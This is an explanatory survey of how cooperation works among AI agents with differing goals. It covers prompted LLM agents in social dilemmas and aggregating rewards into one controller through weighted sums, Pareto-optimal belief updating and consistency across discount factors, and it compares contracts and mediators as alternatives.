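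Most of the agents compensated for greed rather than reciprocating it. Suppose four agents want to keep their total at 60 units, and one of them takes 36. Three compensators would take 8 each, which would protect the stock but reward the greedy agent. Three conditional cooperators would take more, which could deplete the stock but would give the greedy agent a reason to stop. If the agents behaved this way in a real dilemma, they would be more like the altruists in earlier sections than like typical people.

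Other limits concern the design:

- All agents in a condition received the same prompt, so their similarity may come from using one model with one set of instructions.
- The condition with consequences also added arithmetic, regular feedback and the threat of removal, so it isn't clear which of these changed the answers.
- Agents that were removed never answered the questionnaire, and they were the ones that had taken the least.

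Downes and colleagues argue that language models cooperate so readily because they learned to predict text and have never had anything at stake. They cite a study in which Llama-3-8B had a stronger tendency to cooperate before it was trained as an assistant than afterwards. But they also cite evidence that models respond to incentives. In one study, reasoning models became free riders in public goods games. In another, populations of newer models produced worse results for the group when individual gain came first. The uniform cooperation in the pilot is therefore not a general property of language-model agents.

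### Groups with different prompted goals

A prompt can give agents in the same group different goals. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues did this in 2024 with GovSim, the shared-resource simulation that Downes and colleagues adapted. Piatti's team added a newcomer that cared only about its own gain to a group that had been managing its resource sustainably. The group did worse with the newcomer than without it. This is like adding a defector to a population of cooperators, so it doesn't show how a mix of goals compares with a uniform group that is equally cooperative on average.

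A clearer test would use the same model and game with four kinds of group: all selfish, all altruistic, half selfish and half altruistic, and all told to weigh their own and others' payoffs equally. The last group controls for average altruism, which also matters in comparisons of trained agents.

Giving agents different prompts does not necessarily give them different reward functions. An agent told to maximise its own payoff may still cooperate because it expects to benefit later, because it has misjudged the payoffs, or because its training outweighed the instruction. These explanations predict the same action in one game but different responses when the payoffs change.

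A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma could tell some of them apart. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent is prompted to give its partner's payoff a weight of 0.3 and its own a weight of 0.7. As calculated earlier, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. This is the reverse of tit-for-tat, so an agent that merely imitated a familiar description of a "fairly generous" player would probably get it wrong. Tripling every payoff should not change the agent's choices. An agent that passed both tests would be acting as if it had the reward function in its prompt, at least in this game.

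According to a review by Downes and colleagues, a 2026 study found that agents trained on explicit economic preferences behaved more coherently than ordinary ones, and that describing the preferences in a prompt was not enough. Downes and colleagues propose going further and training agents on the consequences of their interactions. They predict that only such agents will show a human-like mix of conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers.

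Training agents on consequences may not be enough to make their behavior varied, since the selfish agents that Madhushani and colleagues trained behaved very similarly to one another. Designers may also need to give agents different rewards to get a population as varied as a human one.

Experiments with prompted goals are still useful evidence about agents that companies deploy with prompts. If two firms instruct their agents to negotiate with each other, the firms need to know how those instructions affect the agents' behaviour, whether or not a reward function could describe it. A company can test this by pairing its agent with some agents that have the same instructions and others that have different ones. The results would apply only to the models and prompts tested, so the company would have to repeat the test if either changed.

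## Should agents with different rewards be merged into one decision-maker?

Merging agents means letting one controller choose all their actions to maximise one combined objective. This ends the conflict between them, but someone first has to decide how much weight each agent's reward gets. Weights that suit everyone at the start can stop suiting them later if the agents hold different beliefs or discount the future at different rates. Agents that keep their own rewards and sign binding contracts can sometimes do as well as a merged controller.

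### Adding up the rewards

The usual combined objective is a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for it in a theorem of 1955, which Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates for learning agents. It has three conditions:

- Each agent, and the merged decision-maker, ranks gambles by their expected utility.
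- If every agent is indifferent between two options, the merged decision-maker is too.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The merged decision-maker's value for any option must then be

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected utility, wᵢ is its weight and c is a constant.

Suppose option X gives two agents utilities of 1 and 0, option Y gives them 0 and 1, and option Z gives both ½ for certain. An expected-utility maximiser values a coin toss between X and Y at the average of their values. Each agent is therefore indifferent between the coin toss and Z, so the merged decision-maker must be as well. Applying the same argument to every gamble shows that the merged decision-maker's utility must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

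The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They can even be negative, unless we also require the merged decision-maker to prefer any option that some agents prefer and none oppose.

### When the majority wins every time

Suppose three shops share a delivery robot that makes one trip a day. Shops 1 and 2 each get a reward of 1 when it goes north, shop 3 gets 1 when it goes south, and each gets 0 otherwise. If a single decision-maker weights the shops' rewards equally, a northern trip is worth 2 and a southern trip 1, so the robot goes north every day and shop 3 never gets a delivery.

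Two other rules divide the robot's trips among the shops. *Maximin* makes the worst-off shop's average reward as high as possible. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the shops' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which here is zero for each shop. If the robot goes north on a share p of days, the product is p × p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3.

| Rule | Days north | Shops 1 and 2, each | Shop 3 | Total | Days north if shop 3's reward triples |
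|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 100% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 75% |
| Nash bargaining | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 67% |

The last column shows how much the robot's schedule depends on the scale of the rewards. If shop 3 gets 3 from each southern trip, maximizing the sum sends the robot south every day, and the majority gets nothing. That may be right if shop 3 really needs deliveries three times as much, but not if it has exaggerated or measures its reward in different units. Maximin instead sends the robot south less often, because shop 3 now needs fewer trips to match the other shops' reward. Only the Nash solution stays the same.

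The Nash solution depends instead on what each shop could get alone. If shop 3 could earn 0.4 a day by hiring a driver, the robot would go north on only 40 per cent of days. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that parties therefore have a reason to overstate their alternatives.

Changing the weights doesn't produce a compromise in this example. With the original rewards, the robot always goes north if shop 3's weight is less than twice that of each other shop, and always goes south if it is more. At exactly twice, every schedule has the same weighted sum. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly to remove such ties.

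In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that a fair lottery can be better than either of its outcomes, which no expected-utility maximiser can accept. A defender of summing utilities can reply that the example leaves out diminishing returns. If each shop's utility is the square root of its share of the trips, equal weights send the robot north on 80 per cent of days and south on the rest. This helps shop 3 only if its utility really has that shape.

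### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's third condition often fails, because people who share a machine may disagree about the facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

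If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the cake's color.

No fixed weights can produce the bet. Suppose Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and halving it is worth 20. Whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets all of it if r is above 2/3, Bob gets all of it if r is below 1/3, and they share it if r is in between.

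Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to move. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs. To achieve this, the robot must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's beliefs, and multiply the result by

wᵢ × Pᵢ(what the robot has observed, given its actions),

where wᵢ is party i's starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that party i gave to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the products are 0.45 and 0.05. Alice now has 90 per cent of the weight and gets the cake.

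The proof still uses a single decision-maker. The robot acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utilities are the real ones, and updates its estimate of the result as evidence arrives. A party whose beliefs about the world prove more accurate therefore also gains more influence over the robot's goal.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested an agent that crosses a grid on behalf of two parties. Party 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with a probability of 0.2. When every move succeeded, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. Party 2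 had given eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so its weight relative to party 1's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value.

In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover. Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party expected to receive as the agent moved. This estimate fell sharply once the agent had turned away from that party's goal, or as soon as the party's weight reached zero. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

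Both parties can want a bet that is bad for them. Halving the cake gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 40, while the bet gives 30 whatever the colour. An observer who thinks the colours equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet instead of 20. Pitis similarly objects that such a policy is poor for the group when the agent knows more than the parties do, and suggests trying to unify their beliefs.

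The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already heard each other's views and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should want to learn from him before she bets. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information, but leaves the procedure for future work.

### When the parties discount the future differently

Parties that agree about the facts may still differ in how much they care about later rewards. Pitis illustrates the problem with two objectives, work and play, which could equally belong to two owners of one machine. Each day, the agent does one or the other. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. These are the totals when we add the two discounted returns:

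| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent recalculates the returns tomorrow, it faces the same table and decides to play again. It puts off work every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

The next table shows what causes the reversal. Seen from day 1, play loses its value much faster than work does.

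| Day | Play, seen from day 1 | Work, seen from day 1 | Play, seen on the day | Work, seen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.243 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action. In this example every day has the same state, so under a Markovian reward the agent either prefers the same action every day or is indifferent. Such a reward therefore cannot make the agent play exactly once.

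Pitis proves that no rule for combining Markovian rewards into one Markovian reward can satisfy both Harsanyi's conditions and *dynamic consistency* for every set of objectives with different discount factors. Dynamic consistency means that what the agent wants today for tomorrow is what it will want when tomorrow comes. If the discount factors are equal, an ordinary weighted sum works.

The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. On day 2, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works as planned. The agent has to store only one extra number per objective, not its whole history. If the state includes these numbers, the combined reward is Markovian again.

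This makes the agent consistent by letting its preferences on day 1 determine all its later choices. After ten steps, play's weight is about 0.3 per cent of work's, so someone who wanted to play on day 11 would have almost no influence. Pitis therefore proposes *historical discounting*, which sets the new weight to η times the updated weight plus (1 − η) times the weight the objective would have if the agent started afresh.

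He tests this on a case where the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the agent's day 1 preferences. With η = 0, it plays for five days before changing to one day in ten, which lowers that value to 2.635. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.105. This is about 3 per cent less than with η = 1, but the agent still ends up acting on its later preferences.

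### What merging gains and what it loses

The main reason to merge agents is efficiency. In the earlier example of the two aisles, a controller maximising total reward would have sent one of the three robots the long way round. But the controller must be able to gather the necessary information and search the joint actions. If it only gives separate agents the combined objective, they can still fail to coordinate, as agents with identical rewards often do.

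Merging also avoids repeated bargaining. Bargaining can fail, as it did between some of Stastny and colleagues' agents, and the losses could be far greater between states. Critch imagines two nations that cannot agree on the policy of a powerful shared AI system. Each might build its own instead, and the race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. But parties that merge still have to bargain over the weights. One negotiation may take less effort than hundreds, but it is harder to conclude because each side knows that the result will govern every later decision.

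A single controller should also make responsibility clearer. If separate agents collide, each developer can blame the other's agent, while a merged system has one operator and one written objective. But having one operator doesn't settle who is responsible for the weights on each party's reward, which the parties may have chosen together.

The weights may be wrong. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making*, point out that designers often don't know users' preferences while the agents are learning. In their example, two commuters can take a taxi, with a fare of 20 and a journey time of 10, or a train, with a fare of 5 each and a time of 30. They split the fare if they share the taxi. If both put a weight of c on money and 1 − c on time, sharing the taxi is better when c is below 0.8, and taking the train is better when it is above 0.8. A designer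 who guesses 0.75 when the true value is 0.85 would therefore choose the taxi for them when the train is better.

One answer is to compute a *coverage set*, which contains at least one best policy for every set of preferences that users might have, and let the users choose from it once they know what they want. Here the set needs only two plans, one where both commuters take a taxi and one where both take the train. But some preferences can't be expressed as fixed weights. For example, a commuter may need to stay within a monthly budget and arrive on time at least three days in four, so the value of a faster journey depends on how much they have spent and how often they have been late that month. Coverage sets for such preferences can be much larger.

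Merging can also destroy information about what individuals want. If shop 3 stopped needing deliveries, the robot in the equal-weights example would keep going north and nobody would notice. If the shops were bidding for trips instead, shop 3 would stop bidding. A merged controller can avoid some of this loss by storing each party's utility separately, as Critch's rule requires. Getting honest reports is harder, because a party can gain by exaggerating how much a decision affects it. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems.

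Rădulescu and colleagues count fault tolerance among the advantages of separate agents, since one can break down without stopping the rest. If each controller fails independently with a probability of 10 per cent, a merged system fails completely 10 per cent of the time, while three separate agents all fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the task needs all three agents, the merged system is more reliable, because at least one of the three fails 27 per cent of the time. Backup controllers can protect a merged system against breakdowns, but not against a mistaken objective, because every copy would share it.

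### Should disagreement be resolved at all?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, object to the aim itself. Writing about AI systems that serve people with different values, they reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They treat lasting disagreement as normal. In their view, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold societies together by managing conflict, without making people's values more alike.

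Leibo and colleagues recommend that designers fit AI systems to their context, let communities customise them, keep adapting them and spread authority over many centres. A merger with one set of weights follows all four recommendations poorly. The parties may also disagree about the weights for the same reasons they disagree about other things. Leibo and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean equal shares, shares according to need or rewards in proportion to effort.

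A supporter of merging can accept much of this. A weighted sum doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so the three shops still want different trips. Critch assumes that disagreements will always exist, and treats a joint policy as a bargain between parties who keep their own values. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can settle some disputes, such as the one about the colour of the cake.

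The objection is stronger against a bargain that nobody can revise. Critch's weights change as evidence arrives, but only by a formula that the parties accepted at the start, and a party whose values change cannot renegotiate. Historical discounting gives later preferences some influence. Regular renegotiation and a right to leave would give them more, but would also bring back some of the bargaining that the merger was supposed to end.

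### Separate rewards under a contract

Instead of merging, agents can keep their own rewards and agree on rules or payments. Traffic laws are a familiar example. A contract works similarly for a particular group by changing what each member earns from certain actions.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the victim 3:

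| Agent 1 / Agent 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 → 3, 2 |
| Defect | 5, 0 → 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, an agent facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, and an agent facing a defector earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Any payment above 2 would make cooperation the dominant strategy. Selfish agents have a reason to sign, because they get 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it. Their total of 6 is the most a merged controller could achieve, and in equilibrium nobody has to pay.

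*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extends this to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, and the others can accept or refuse it. If the agents can observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every *subgame-perfect* equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' policies are also in equilibrium from every later point in the game, which rules out empty threats.) Repeating a game does not guarantee this, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

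Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts against separate training, joint training under one controller, and a method that lets agents give rewards away as gifts. A contract is effective because payment depends on the other agent's promise to cooperate, and a giver cannot attach that condition to a gift. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), covers single-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

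The guarantee covers the agents' total reward, not how they divide it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can add a signing fee of just under 2. The other agent accepts because it still gets slightly more than the 1 it would get by refusing, and the proposer gets nearly 5. The Nash bargaining solution would give each agent 3. Letting agents take turns proposing, or limiting fees, might bring the result closer to that split.

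Payments can also improve on the three shops' compromises. Suppose the robot goes north every day, and shops 1 and 2 each pay shop 3 a third of their reward. Each shop then gets 2/3. Shop 3 does better than under maximin or Nash bargaining, the other two do at least as well, and the total stays at 2. This works only if a payment is worth as much to the shop that receives it as to the shop that makes it. Shops 1 and 2 also need a reason to pay, such as a rule that the robot runs only if all its owners agree.

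Another arrangement merges the agents' decisions but not their rewards. A *mediator* announces what it will do for any agent that delegates its choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Agent 1 would then earn:

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
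| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting and is better when the other agent delegates too. The agents don't have to pay each other or agree on a common objective, but they must trust the mediator to follow its announced plan.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these mechanisms on six language models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Unlike Downes and colleagues' pilot, these games involved a real dilemma. Without a mechanism, all the models defected throughout.

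The models then played every match-up under each of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, reputation with changing partners, mediation and contracts. Contracts and mediation were the most effective. Cooperation through repetition became much weaker when partners varied. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, and this increased cooperation under the mechanisms. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so the results don't depend on generosity.

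In these games, a signed contract changes the payoffs automatically. Outside the games, someone has to observe what each agent did and collect the payment, which is difficult when agents see different things or can leave before they pay. The parties also have to foresee which actions will matter. A delivery contract that penalises blocking the aisles does not penalise a robot for occupying every charging point. A merged controller would count the resulting delay in its total without needing a specific rule.
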